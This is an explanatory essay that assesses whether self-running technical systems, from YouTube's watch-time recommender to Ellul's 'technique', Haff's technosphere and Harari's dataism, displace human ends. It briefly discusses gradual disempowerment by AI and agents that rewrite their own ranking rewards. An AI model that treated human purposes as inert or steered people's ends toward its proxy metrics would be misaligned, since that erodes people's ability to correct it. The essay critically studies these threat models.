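# Could self-running technical systems displace human purposes with data-driven optimisation?

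## What the claim says

Philosophers, sociologists and, more recently, AI researchers have argued that technology can change what human activity is for, as well as how people carry it out. The general claim is that technical systems which measure, compare and improve their own performance can come to determine the purposes people serve, without anyone intending it. This differs from the more familiar fear of an AI system that pursues its own goals and resists correction, because here every machine may work exactly as designed.

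The claim comes in several versions. Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, writing in the decades after the Second World War, held that efficient methods have grown into a system with its own rules, and that people fit their purposes to it. Dataism is the view that the value of anything lies in its contribution to data processing, which would leave human purposes with no special standing. The argument from competitive selection is that organisations and practices that outgrow their rivals will spread, whatever anyone intends. Recent writing on "gradual disempowerment" uses this argument to forecast that people will slowly lose influence as AI replaces their participation in the economy, culture and the state. Others reject all of these versions, arguing that people set the ends throughout and that talk of technology as a force hides who sets them. The historian Leo Marx, for example, wrote that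 technology as such "makes nothing happen" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*).

### A platform that ranks by watch time

A video platform may have millions of clips but room on the screen for only ten. A model predicts how long each viewer would watch each clip, and the platform puts the clips with the longest predicted times at the top. Engineers also test changes by showing some users a new layout or ranking formula and comparing their viewing time with everyone else's. They keep the change if those users watch longer, then test another.

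Suppose a viewer opens the platform because her bicycle brakes squeal. She wants a clip so she can fix the brakes, she wants working brakes so she can ride, and she wants to ride so she can see a friend. Her friend's company is a final end, something she wants for its own sake, and everything earlier in the chain is a means. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the distinction between means and final ends with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains that a thing has intrinsic value insofar as its value depends on its internal properties. A wedding ring can matter for its own sake because of who wore it, which is not an internal property of the ring. The claim about technology needs only the idea of wanting something for its own sake, so it doesn't depend on any view of where value comes from.

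The platform performs optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting a system so that a stated quantity goes up or down. That quantity is the system's objective, and here it is watch time. The choice of objective matters a good deal. In an invented example, a clip with a lurid thumbnail draws clicks from 10 of every 100 people who see it, and they watch for 3 minutes on average. A brake-repair tutorial draws only 4 clicks per 100, but those viewers stay for 10 minutes. Each showing of the clip therefore yields 0.3 minutes of viewing and each showing of the tutorial yields 0.4, so the platform ranks the tutorial first, although it would rank the clip first if the objective were clicks.

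But nobody in this story wants minutes of viewing for their own sake. The viewer wants her brakes fixed, and the company wants revenue, which is itself a means. The minutes are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. YouTube (2012) told video makers that it had moved from counting views to counting watch time because it took more watching as a sign that people were happier with what they found. The same post mentioned that more viewing also brings more revenue.

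The real YouTube came close to the imagined platform in the mid-2010s. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016), as quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), describes a ranking objective that was constantly tuned through live tests but was "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression". YouTube has since added other measures. In a later account of its recommender, the company concedes that not all watch time is equal, and describes asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counting only the time spent on videos with four or five, and training a model to predict the ratings of people who never answered. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own and that the weights vary from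 person to person and from moment to moment. (A YouTube employee conducted the interview, and it came with no supporting data.) So a platform that looks only at watch time is a simplification. But a predicted star rating is also a proxy, though perhaps a better one, and YouTube continues to test its system. Beaupré spoke of hundreds of experiments at any time, and said that the company would not have released a redesign of the desktop homepage if it had reduced viewing.

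Video makers can use a small version of the same procedure. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can upload up to three titles or thumbnails, which the platform shows to different viewers for up to two weeks. Everyone then sees the one with the highest watch time, unless the creator picks another.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, who work at Google, put the structure into symbols for YouTube's ranking. There are two searches, one inside the other:

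θ*(Φ) = arg min L(θ, Φ)

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

The first line describes training. Given a set-up Φ, the training procedure looks for the model weights θ that minimise L, the error on a proxy reward. The second line describes what engineers traditionally do around the training. Within limits on cost, they look for the set-up whose trained model scores highest on M, the business metrics that the company observes once real viewers use the model. Φ includes the definition of the reward itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get better at a badly chosen reward while users become less satisfied, and the engineers' search is there to catch this. But M is also a proxy, because nobody directly observes long-term satisfaction, which Wang and colleagues call the actual goal. Checking the reward against M therefore leaves open whether M tracks what viewers want.

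### What "autonomous" can mean

A process may be *unattended*, meaning that it runs without an operator, *unsteerable*, meaning that no one person can redirect it, or *self-extending*, meaning that it maintains itself and adds to itself. A process can easily have one of these properties without another. A thermostat is unattended, but anyone in the room can turn it down. English spelling is unsteerable, but everyone who writes English is one of its operators. A wood renews itself and spreads into the next field, but its owner can still cut it down.

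The video platform is unattended from one moment to the next, since no employee picks the clips. Whether it is steerable depends on who is trying. A single viewer can delete her history or leave, but this changes little beyond her own screen. The company can do much more. YouTube says that views immediately fell by 20 per cent when it added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and that it kept the change.

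Self-extension used to be the weakest part of the comparison because people had to think up every improvement, but that has begun to change. In Wang and colleagues' system, agents based on Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the ranking model, write the code, train the result and test it on live traffic. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual workflow, and their changes beat 64 per cent of the previous six months' manual launches on a YouTube-wide metric. The individual gains are small. For example, one agent's new reward definition raised that metric by 0.05 per cent.

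Wang and colleagues say this agent could redefine the business logic of success. That seems too strong. The agent rewrote the reward, but its instructions listed the metrics to raise, in order of importance, and those metrics were the standard for judging the new reward.

Meta (2026) describes a similar agent for the models that rank its advertisements. It runs experiments over days or weeks, shutting down while a training job is in progress and resuming when it ends. An engineer approves the plan and the computing budget beforehand, and the agent pauses or stops when it reaches the limit. By Meta's own figures, three engineers now produce proposals for eight models, where each model used to need two engineers. *RecHarness* (2026), which surveys several of these systems, reports low success rates when a language model freely decides where to explore, because each idea has to be tested in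 a noisy and expensive trial. Present systems of this kind partly extend themselves, but towards targets that people have set.

The general claim is about something broader than any one of these programs. An autonomous process here is one that continues and develops without anyone directing it as a whole, whether or not it has a mind. A recommender that a company controls may not qualify, but the whole system of interactions among platforms, advertisers, video makers and viewers might.

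### How an end can lose its place

Displacement of ends means that people's final ends used to guide an activity and something else now does. This, too, can happen in more than one way.

In the simplest case, the process takes no account of the human purpose. When YouTube based its suggestions on clicks, for example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on a promising thumbnail and get a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion might be another fan talking about the match. The system counted each click as a success, but the viewer would still want highlights and could act on that by closing the page.

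Human ends can also change to fit the available means, which Winner calls "reverse adaptation". In the passages that Mars Hill Audio reprints, he describes people who come to value speed, efficiency and precise measurement for their own sake. Someone who started out wanting to teach carpentry through videos and now cares about the retention rate itself has changed ends in this way. By contrast, YouTube complained in a 2012 post that some video makers were cutting their videos short to improve their retention rate, and that others were padding theirs to collect more minutes. Those people had changed their methods, but the post gives no evidence that they had stopped wanting an audience or an income.

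The remaining possibility, which is harder to notice, is that people still sincerely profess an end but it no longer affects any decision. Winner, summarising Ellul, says that people take their ends as known and put all their effort into the means, until the ends are inert. YouTube's stated mission, for example, is to give everyone a voice and show them the world. That mission would be inert if YouTube would make the same decisions about launches, budgets and promotions under a different one. An inert end no longer affects any part of the activity, whereas an ignored end still has some effect, as the tennis fan's does when she leaves.

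Human purposes can be displaced without computers. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton published an essay about officials for whom following the rules becomes the purpose of the job. *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957) explains that a large office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it encourages devotion to the rules. It encourages more than it strictly needs as a safety margin, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension reward the people who conform. Officials gradually become attached to the rules themselves rather than the organisation's aims, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton calls this the displacement of goals. The devotion to rules that generally makes the office efficient then causes problems in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

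His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence, and the authorities held that the expedition had interrupted his. He had travelled on an American-flagged ship to a base called Little America, in territory the United States had a claim to, but the naturalisation bureau said it could not presume to treat the base as American soil.

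The ruling makes a good story but is rather thin evidence. It shows that officials applied a rule where it defeated the evident purpose, but not why. They may have come to value the rule for its own sake, in which case their ends had changed, or they may merely have thought that the law left them no choice, in which case they kept their original ends but did not act on them. Merton's essay describes a mechanism and gives examples, but does not measure how often it operates. It does establish that the idea makes sense without any machine, and even without optimisation, since nobody in the naturalisation bureau was trying to increase a number. Merton had already described the general pattern in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), where he wrote of groups in which activities that began as means become ends in themselves.

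### Which combinations would be alarming

Most combinations of these pieces are ordinary. A lift runs unattended and works the same way whatever people's reasons for using it. No single driver controls rush-hour traffic, and it frustrates the end that nearly all drivers share of getting home. Changed ends are often welcome. Many people take up running for their health and come to love it, and a viewer may develop a lasting interest in mathematics from videos a recommender suggests. Merton's officials are a nuisance, but a legislature can rewrite the residence rule, and an applicant who still wants citizenship will keep complaining until it does.

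That complaint makes the ordinary cases tolerable. Correction usually begins when someone wants something the process fails to deliver, and it succeeds if that person, or enough people together, can change the process. People whose ends have been altered don't complain, because they now want what they get, while people whose ends are inert still complain but without effect. If no one person can redirect the process, the people complaining have to act together, which is slower and may never happen. If the process also maintains and extends itself, they can't wait for it to run down.

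The alarming case therefore combines three conditions: nobody can redirect the process alone, it keeps itself going and growing, and people's purposes have either changed to fit it or stopped making any difference. On the platform, the testing would continue and spread without anyone making fresh decisions, and no company or government could turn it towards another objective alone. Viewers would either have come to want whatever raised the figure or have wants that no longer affected the process. An unattended recommender alone falls well short of this, as does a clerk who loves the rulebook.

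## Technology that reshapes human ends

Jacques Ellul, who taught law at Bordeaux, argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern society was already beyond anyone's control, that it kept extending itself, and that human purposes no longer guided it. In his foreword to the English translation, the sociologist Robert Merton took Ellul's essential point to be that this happens without anyone planning or willing it. He added that readers need not agree with Ellul to learn from him.

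Ellul called what had taken over "technique", a term that covers far more than machines. *Coming to Grips with Ellul* (2006) quotes his definition, which includes every method, in any field of activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that has "absolute efficiency" for its stage of development. Assembly lines, propaganda campaigns and the organisation of an army are all technique. People have always had techniques, but Ellul thought that until the eighteenth century they were local, spread slowly and left people room to refuse them. For example, a Roman could live as a hermit, and the law could do little about it.

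### Six characteristics of technique

Ellul thinks everyone has noticed that technique replaces spontaneity with logical procedure and nature with an artificial world, and he discusses these two traits only briefly. He discusses six others at much greater length.

Jacques Ellul uses *automatism* to mean that the most efficient method selects itself. Once people have measured the alternatives, he says, they can no more choose between a better method and a worse one than they can choose whether 4 is greater than 3. In his example, when surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation, nobody decides whether medicine should include it. "The human being is no longer in any sense the agent of choice," he writes, only a device for recording results.

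*Self-augmentation* means that technique grows in response to the problems it creates. Households installed waste-disposal units in their kitchen sinks to save work, and the waste polluted the rivers. Towns then needed a new way to purify their drinking water. The bacteria that break down the waste need a lot of oxygen, so people had to find a way to add oxygen to the rivers. Nobody asked for this whole series of changes, though each step was a reasonable response to the one before.

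Ellul states two laws of this growth: within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to be geometric because techniques combine with one another. He offers no derivation, but counting possible combinations illustrates the idea. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the techniques roughly quadruples the pairs. If any number of techniques can combine, each new one more than doubles the number of possible combinations. But most combinations are useless, and someone has to find and pay for the useful ones, so the count is a poor guide to how fast useful inventions arrive.

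*Monism* means that all techniques form one whole, so people can't keep the good ones and drop the rest. Ellul argues, for example, that researchers had to develop the atomic bomb before atomic power, because a power station poses all of the bomb's problems and several more. The history doesn't support him very well, since Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction, the process inside a nuclear power station, in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb exploded. Ellul also admits that governments spent so much on this research because they were preparing for war, which is not a technical reason.

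*Linking* means that one technique makes others necessary. For example, a firm that buys bookkeeping machines also has to reorganise how it enters, groups, totals and compares its stock records, or the machines are useless.

*Universalism* is the spread of technique to every country and every activity. Politics used to be an art that depended on personal gifts. In Ellul's account, Lenin turned it into a method that even a mediocre politician could apply with fair results, and his opponents then needed a method of their own or far greater resources.

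*Autonomy*, finally, means that technique develops without regard to moral judgement. To be sure of catching criminals, the police have to know what everybody is doing, so better police methods lead towards surveillance of the whole population. Ellul insists this is "no perverse decision on the part of some party or government". A change of heart among the technicians would not help either, since it would only make them worse technicians.

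### Efficiency needs an output

But efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and somebody has to decide what counts as output. For example, one operation for an illness might save 95 patients in 100 but leave most of them in lasting pain, while another saves 90 and leaves hardly any in pain. Surgeons can measure all of this, but they can't say which operation is more efficient until someone decides how to weigh survival against pain. Methods can be compared like 3 and 4 only when their results are already on one scale.

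Ellul's own examples assume some end by which efficiency is judged. In politics, he writes, "if a desired result is stipulated," no choice remains between technical and non-technical means, but stipulating a result sets an end. He also explains that manufacturers who had concentrated their plants as far as possible began to spread them out again because the old method had turned out to be less efficient from another point of view. He doesn't say who changed the point of view, or why. *The Sociology of Technique*, a recent chapter on Ellul, makes the dependence on ends explicit by defining technique as the most efficient way to attain the goals of organisations.

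Ellul's remarks on capitalism are even more awkward for him. He reports that companies bought up patents for new machines and never used them, and that in 1933 buyers acquired the machinery of England's largest glass factory and destroyed it. In these cases owners chose profit over the more efficient machine. Ellul reads them as a sign that automatism will eventually crush capitalism, much as Marx predicted. That forecast has fared badly, since the Soviet Union, where technical progress was supposedly unrestricted, collapsed in 1991, and private firms still run most of the world's industry.

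If Ellul's claim is that technique chooses without any human end, his argument still tacitly relies on such ends. He can more easily defend the position Winner attributes to him, that technological society rests on human ideals such as profit, comfort and convenience, which nobody examines any more. A hospital may count survivors because it always has. Somebody once chose survival as the output in the ratio, but so long ago that people no longer notice the choice. This is an inert end in the sense used in the previous section. It makes Ellul's claim weaker, since people could revise the output if they thought about it, and he needs to explain why they generally don't.

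### How measurement settles what people aim at

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, describes one way technology can reshape human ends. People judge how well a technique is working by using other techniques, such as tests, surveys and statistics. Each of these measures some results and misses others, and the results it measures tend to become the output. The rest can be neglected without anyone deciding that they are worthless.

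His example is the American college entrance test. A computer could score only pupils' pencil marks on an answer sheet from a four-hour examination. Pupils and teachers soon learned what earned a good score, and many pupils spent most of their last year at school practising for the test. Because the multiple-choice papers required no writing, people began to worry that pupils were losing the ability to write. An official of the testing organisation said it had heard from teachers that schools wouldn't value writing unless the test required it.

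This answers much of the objection to Ellul by explaining how an output can become established without anyone ever adopting it as an end. But people did choose the test, presumably because colleges needed a cheap way to compare many applicants. And the teachers who complained still wanted their pupils to write. Their wish had lost much of its influence on lessons, but it would have been powerless only if complaining to the testing organisation could change nothing.

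Winner also describes the plainest form of reverse adaptation, in which people's own ends have shifted. He mocks the fashion for speed-reading courses, which judge reading by how much information is taken in per minute. Nietzsche advised readers to go for a walk and think over what they had found. A reader who has come to want speed for its own sake has given up the reflection Nietzsche recommended, and has probably not noticed.

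Some of Winner's other examples are less convincing. He says that general ends turn into demands for particular equipment, so the wish to get about becomes a wish for a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator and a supermarket. He remarks that he votes for the entire network of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, every time he switches on his typewriter. But someone who switches on a typewriter wants to write. She depends on the network and has a reason to support it, but she wants it only as a means. Such dependence can make a system very hard to give up, but it need not change anyone's final ends.

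### Why large systems might control their own ends

Winner's larger argument is about organisations. An electricity company, for example, might be planning a power station that will take ten years to build.

The station will need coal, a railway to carry the coal, a grid to carry the power and customers to buy it. Large technical systems are all like this. Their parts depend on one another, and each system depends on others outside it. A failure at any point can stop the whole, so the managers try to bring whatever they depend on under their control. They might buy the mine or sign a long contract with the railway. Winner calls this planning, by which he means foresight combined with control. Organisations that can't plan will fail, and if the failure became general, society would suffer from what he calls technological apraxia. (Apraxia is a medical term for losing the ability to carry out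 intended movements.)

But the company also depends on what people want. If households decide in the ninth year to use less electricity, the station becomes a ruinous mistake. Public purposes are therefore a source of uncertainty, like the coal supply, and the managers have the same reason to control them. Winner hypothesises that beyond a certain level of development, freely chosen and strongly asserted purposes become "a luxury that can no longer be permitted". He points out that this result is absurd if rationality means fitting means to ends, but exemplary if it means putting technical parts in good order.

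The early steps of the argument seem right, but the last is weaker, because managers who worry about demand don't have to shape it. They can forecast it, build smaller stations, keep some capacity spare, or share the risk with other companies. They may also try to shape demand and fail. The argument does show that organisations are under constant pressure to influence the purposes they serve, and this pressure should be greatest where equipment is expensive, slow to build and useless for anything else.

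Winner describes five patterns that this pressure produces. He explains that when he writes of "the system" acting, he means the combined behaviour of large organisations in which people are constantly thinking and acting.

In textbook economics, customers discipline a producer through the market. Winner, following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, describes three ways a firm can avoid this. It can buy its suppliers or sales outlets, use its size to dictate terms to smaller firms, or sign contracts that fix prices and quantities years ahead.

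Organisations also influence the politicians and regulators who are meant to limit them. Winner cites the railways, oil companies and public utilities, and says it surprises no one that Standard Oil spends millions fighting laws against pollution. He thinks the best examples are public agencies that can write their own instructions, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, so the pattern doesn't depend on private greed.

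An organisation that has achieved its purpose may look for another. Winner, writing after NASA had put men on the Moon, asks what the agency was to do next. It proposed a space shuttle, aircraft that take off from very short runways, missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids. Winner says the underlying argument was always that the country mustn't break up such a splendid team. "Give the system something to do," he writes. "Anything." The same reasoning supports military aircraft. The nation may come to need a bomber it didn't otherwise need, because the manufacturer depends on the contract and Seattle or Los Angeles depends on the manufacturer.

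Companies also use advertising and product design to create the wants they satisfy. Winner doesn't call such wants false, since a man who says he must have an automatic garage-door opener really does want one. Winner argues that the want didn't arise independently, because a large organisation needed people to have it, but this leaves open whether the man has lost anything.

In the remaining pattern, an organisation justifies its expansion by pointing to a crisis, usually a threat or a shortage. For example, a defence department reports that the enemy is ahead in the type of weapon the department wants to build. This works best when two countries do it at once, since each can point to the other. In a shortage, the organisation that announces the problem often holds nearly all the information about it. Outsiders can see that fuel is scarce, but they can't easily find out what caused the scarcity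 or what else might relieve it. Winner's favourite case, which combines two patterns, is the power companies that spent millions advertising electric appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

These cases are familiar enough to make the theory plausible, but Winner picked them because they fit. He suggests testing it by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumers' yearly spending follows his pattern and how much follows the ordinary one, where people choose an end and then find the means, but he doesn't do this himself. Some of his examples also turned out badly for the organisations involved. NASA, which he describes as searching for missions, got its shuttle but not its asteroid colonies. He also lists the American supersonic airliner, which Congress had stopped paying for in 1971 and which never flew.

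A simpler explanation may be that all five patterns are ordinary cases of organised groups looking after themselves, and that they merely happen to involve technology. In each pattern, particular people benefit, such as managers who keep their positions or cities that keep their jobs. A change of management could help distinguish this explanation from Winner's. If people with quite different ideals took over NASA or a power company and soon did the same things as their predecessors, the structure of the organisation would explain more than the motives of those who run it. Winner himself asks whether new management would make a difference, and his theory holds only if it would make little.

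### How far Winner accepts autonomy

Despite his title, Winner doesn't believe that technology literally runs itself. He says that nobody, including Ellul, has claimed that technical means are wholly separate from human wants. He compares society to a car whose steering has become unreliable. Someone is at the wheel, but the driver no longer controls the car in the way people suppose when they think of technology as a tool. He also accepts that markets influence which inventions appear and that his five patterns are not universal. Sometimes people choose an end and then find a suitable means, and often the two processes mix. He predicts that reverse adaptation will become more important as large systems dominate more of life.

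Winner openly disagrees with Ellul's view that techniques converge on a single centre. Ellul thought that separate electricity networks eventually join up because separation is costly, that other systems do the same, and that in the end only the state can coordinate them all. Winner finds this untenable given his account of reverse adaptation. If agencies and companies can so often get governments to adopt their purposes, it is hard to see the state as controlling the whole arrangement.

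Winner's view is therefore closer to the claim that large organisations have some power over the purposes they are supposed to serve, and reasons to want more. This falls short of the alarming combination in the previous section because customers, voters and legislators keep some independent influence, although the organisations' incentives work against it.

### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a physicist by training who became a professor of geology and engineering at Duke University, treats all the world's technology and most of its people as one physical system, comparable to the atmosphere or the oceans. He calls this system the technosphere. It includes phones, farm animals, armies, legal treatises, schools and political parties, and it grew piece by piece without anyone designing it.

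Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, gives six rules for how it works. (The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the planet.) In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Inaccessibility: large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts.
2. Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence the behaviour of large technological systems.
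3. Control: a person cannot control a technological system that has more kinds of behaviour than he has.
4. Reciprocity: a person can interact directly only with systems of about his own size.
5. Performance: the parts of a system, including people, do work that keeps the system going.
6. Provision: the system enables, compels or rewards its parts so that they go on doing that work.

A railway illustrates most of these. A commuter deals with the national network only through a ticket inspector or a timetable, and she can argue with the inspector but not with the network. She doesn't drive the trains, but her fares and her job help keep them running, and they take her to work.

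The rule of control is the most interesting for the question of who sets the ends. When Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, calls the system effectively autonomous, he refers to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety puts a limit on any controller:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If 100 different disturbances can strike a system and its controller has 20 different responses, the controller can at best narrow the results to 5 outcomes. A single person facing the world economy has very few responses. But the law assumes that a given response never brings two different disturbances to the same outcome, and much regulation works because that assumption doesn't hold. A ban on a poisonous paint has much the same result whatever each of a thousand factories was planning to do with it. Controlling one feature of a system is also far easier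 than controlling everything about it. Finally, Haff's rule is about one person, whereas a government can combine the responses of many thousands of people.

### Does the technosphere have a purpose?

In later work, Haff adds that every system, including the technosphere, has an "intrinsic purpose", which is to ensure its own survival. He calls this purpose a physical property that emerges from how a system is organised, and doesn't mean that the technosphere is conscious or intends anything.

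It is hard to see what the idea that systems aim to survive adds to the fact that systems that failed to hold together have disappeared. Those that remain will look as though they had been trying to survive. The difficulty is worse because Haff (2018), in *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*, applies his rules to everything from mobile phones to military alliances. A phone does very little to ensure its own survival. Its owner charges it for a few years and then replaces it. If being charged by its owner counts as pursuing a purpose, then "purpose" only means that the phone still works.

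The idea predicts more when combined with the rule of provision, because together they imply that the technosphere will provide for people insofar as it needs their work. One could test this by looking at how societies treat people who no longer contribute. Rich countries spend large sums on pensions and care for the very old, which seems to contradict the prediction. A defender might reply that the promise of a pension keeps younger people at work. That may be true, but if every kind of care for people counts as maintenance of the system, no evidence could count against the rule. If the prediction were true, people would be safe only as long as they were useful, which is less comforting than the word "provision" suggests.

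In 2014 Haff also made an argument from energy, based on the principle of maximum entropy production. Entropy production measures how quickly a system turns concentrated, usable energy into dispersed heat. A heater that gives off 3,000 watts in surroundings at 300 kelvin (about 27°C) produces entropy at a rate of 3,000 ÷ 300, or 10 watts per kelvin. According to the principle, a system that could settle into any of several steady states will settle into the one where this rate is highest. If this held for the technosphere, people and machines together would tend to use energy as fast as circumstances allowed, whatever anyone wanted it for. Haff calls the principle unproven. Even if it proved true of winds and ocean currents, someone would still have to show that it governs a system whose members can choose to use less energy, for example by voting for a fuel tax.

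In his 2023 chapter, Haff argues that when energy is abundant, the technosphere has more ways to increase its energy use than to keep it fixed. That may be so, but there are also more ways to decrease it than to keep it fixed, and counting the possibilities doesn't show which ones will happen. Growth needs a further cause, which Haff finds in feedback between people and the system. People use energy to make discoveries, which improve their lives and open up new uses for energy.

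This mechanism is more believable, but it depends on people wanting the improvements. Haff thinks rising energy use is essential to human well-being, because health care and preparation for disasters require it, but that it can't continue forever, because harmful side effects will eventually arrive faster than people can respond. As a short-term compromise, he proposes that people support growth in energy use in return for directing more of the energy to medicine or to removing carbon from the air. If people can do that, they have a say in what the technosphere is for, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to abandon the idea of control.

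### The reply from Earth-system science

Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, accept much of Haff's picture, including that technology constrains what people can do. A rapid change to renewable energy is difficult, for instance, because the owners of coal mines and oil wells want to recover their investment and much of society wants to keep using coal and oil. But they see "at best mixed evidence" that technology follows a course independent of human intentions. Governments around the world banned CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, for example, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power.

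One of Donges and colleagues' objections is that Haff compares the wrong things. He sets a single person against a planetary system, so it is unsurprising that he finds the person powerless. Donges and colleagues add a layer in between. Individuals influence governments, churches, campaigns and other institutions, which in turn influence the energy system or the internet. They call the power of institutions over technology "macro-agency". It arises from what individuals do, but it follows its own rules and habits and can be slow to change. Technology also shapes the institutions that govern it, so the two develop together.

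They call it "perhaps the most fundamental shortcoming" of Haff's concept that human reflection seems to have no consequences in it. People think about their relation to the world and change what they do as a result. A theory of society can therefore change the society it describes, which doesn't happen with a theory of the oceans. If enough people believed that nobody could redirect technology, they would stop trying, and the theory would look truer than it was.

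They also argue, less convincingly, that if Haff were right, efforts such as the United Nations' development goals would be futile, and that his theory is incompatible with a humanitarian approach to sustainability. Haff replied in 2023 that physical necessity limits which goals people can achieve, whatever their principles. He is surely right, since a theory can be discouraging and still be true. But his reply doesn't address the ban on CFCs, which is factual evidence against his theory.

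That ban shows that institutions can remove a substance from worldwide use for a reason unconnected with efficiency, which counts against the strongest readings of both Ellul and Haff. But manufacturers found substitutes and people kept their refrigerators, so the ban didn't change the purpose of refrigeration or require anyone to use less energy. Haff could accept it as a change of parts. A harder test would be a society that deliberately turned a system it relied on towards a different purpose, accepting real sacrifices to do so. Donges and colleagues mention Germany's energy transition, the plans that followed the Paris climate agreement and the campaign to withdraw investment from fossil fuels, but in 2017 much of this was still only intended.

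*Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) argues without reservation that the technosphere is autonomous and calls the impression of human control "a pre-scientific delusion". *Gaian Systems*, by contrast, objects that Haff champions the technosphere's interests, and argues that a humane technosphere is conceivable and may be achievable.

Donges and colleagues also discuss World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. It simulates population, capital, farming, resources and pollution, and contains no planner who chooses between possible futures. They say that it does "a remarkably good job" of matching what happened over about four decades from the early 1970s. This fits Haff's view, but it doesn't show that collective choice was impossible, because the model could also have matched events if people mostly didn't exercise that choice. Testing these explanations would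 require a model that includes the institutions that might have acted and the ways in which people influence them, and Donges and colleagues propose building models of that kind.

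## Data processing as the measure of value

Dataism starts from a belief about what matters, whereas Ellul and Haff start from what methods and machines do. The worry is that people who hold this belief will give up their own purposes willingly.

In a February 2013 New York Times column, the American columnist David Brooks called "data-ism" the rising philosophy of the day. Its adherents assume that people should measure whatever they can, that data are a clear lens free of emotion and ideology, and that data will let people predict the future. Brooks was curious but not convinced. Two months later, in *What You'll Do Next* (Brooks, 2013), he compared big data to the football coach who sits high above the field and sees patterns that others miss, while the head coach and players still have to be on the field. He thought most advocates understood that data is "a tool, not a worldview".

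The complaint is older than the word "data-ism". Infostory's *Data-ism and Data Mania, 2013 and 1971* (2013) sets Brooks's column beside a 1971 warning about "data mania", in which people who handle information were accused of measuring a man by how much storage his file takes up.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made dataism far more ambitious in his book *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016. Brooks's version was mainly about knowledge, but the creed Harari describes also measures the value of anything by its contribution to data processing. In *Dataism Explained*, an extract from the book, Harari adds that dataists believe the universe consists of data flows. They see *King Lear* and the flu virus as two patterns of data that can be analysed with the same concepts. In another passage, Harari treats humanity as a single data-processing system with individual people as its chips.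 History is then the process of making the system more efficient by adding processors, making them more varied, connecting them and letting data move more freely between them. On this view, a large city is better than a small village because it contains more processors, regardless of what it is like to live there.

Harari thinks dataism may win, but he doesn't recommend it. In the Noema interview *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he said, "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good." Moulaison points out in the essay *Dialektik des Dataismus* that Harari, in the book, calls the criticism of dataist dogma the century's most urgent political and economic project. The Dublin Review of Books, reviewing his *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), reports that he still prefers the liberal ideal to any alternative. Readers can easily miss his reservations because he writes long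 passages in the voice of a believer. He keeps much less distance from the creed's scientific premises than from its values.

### From organic algorithms to obsolete people

Harari's argument begins with biology. In *The rise of the useless class*, another extract from the book, Harari (2017) writes that every animal is a collection of organic algorithms shaped by natural selection. An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into a result by definite steps, as long division does. An abacus gives the same answer whether its beads are wood, iron or plastic. Harari concludes that there is no reason to think living cells can perform calculations that a computer will never match.

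Harari then separates intelligence from consciousness. Driving a car or diagnosing a disease used to require a conscious being, but only because nothing else could do it. Harari claims that 99 per cent of human qualities and abilities are redundant in most modern jobs, so a program has to beat people only at the remaining 1 per cent. A robot hunter-gatherer would be much harder to build than a robot taxi driver or cardiologist, because it would have to track mammoths, find edible mushrooms and bandage wounds.

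Harari fears that this will produce a "useless class" of unemployable people. He cites a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. He presents their figure for each job as the chance that people will have lost it by 2033. But Frey and Osborne estimated only which jobs computers could technically take over, and employers may have reasons not to switch.

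The third step concerns self-knowledge. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, also called *Homo Deus* (Harari, 2017), Harari used the example of Amazon's Kindle, which records which pages a reader reads quickly and where she stops. A camera could also record when she laughs or looks bored, and sensors on her body could record her heart rate at each sentence. By the end of *War and Peace*, Amazon would have a complete record of what moved her, even though she would have forgotten most of the book. Harari said that with enough data and computing power, a company could build an algorithm that "knows you better than you know yourself".

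People would then let such algorithms decide for them. Harari writes that medieval Europeans asked what God wanted, and that humanists later taught people to ask what they themselves felt. In his account, this is why the customer is always right and why governments hold elections. If an outside algorithm reads people's feelings more accurately than they do, they might sensibly ask it what to study, whom to marry and how to vote. *Homo Deus* illustrates the change with the navigation app Waze. At first Waze is an oracle, whose directions the driver may ignore. If it also drives the car, it becomes her agent, though she still picks the destination. It becomes a sovereign when it starts to manage the drivers, for example by sending only some of them down a clear side road because sending everyone that way would block it.

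Finally, Dataists judge the value of human experience by its function in processing data, so the experience loses its value when a program performs that function better. Harari writes that when cars replaced carriages, "we didn't upgrade the horses – we retired them", and that perhaps *Homo sapiens* should be retired too. Until then, people would be valued for the data they supply.

### What Harari has changed since

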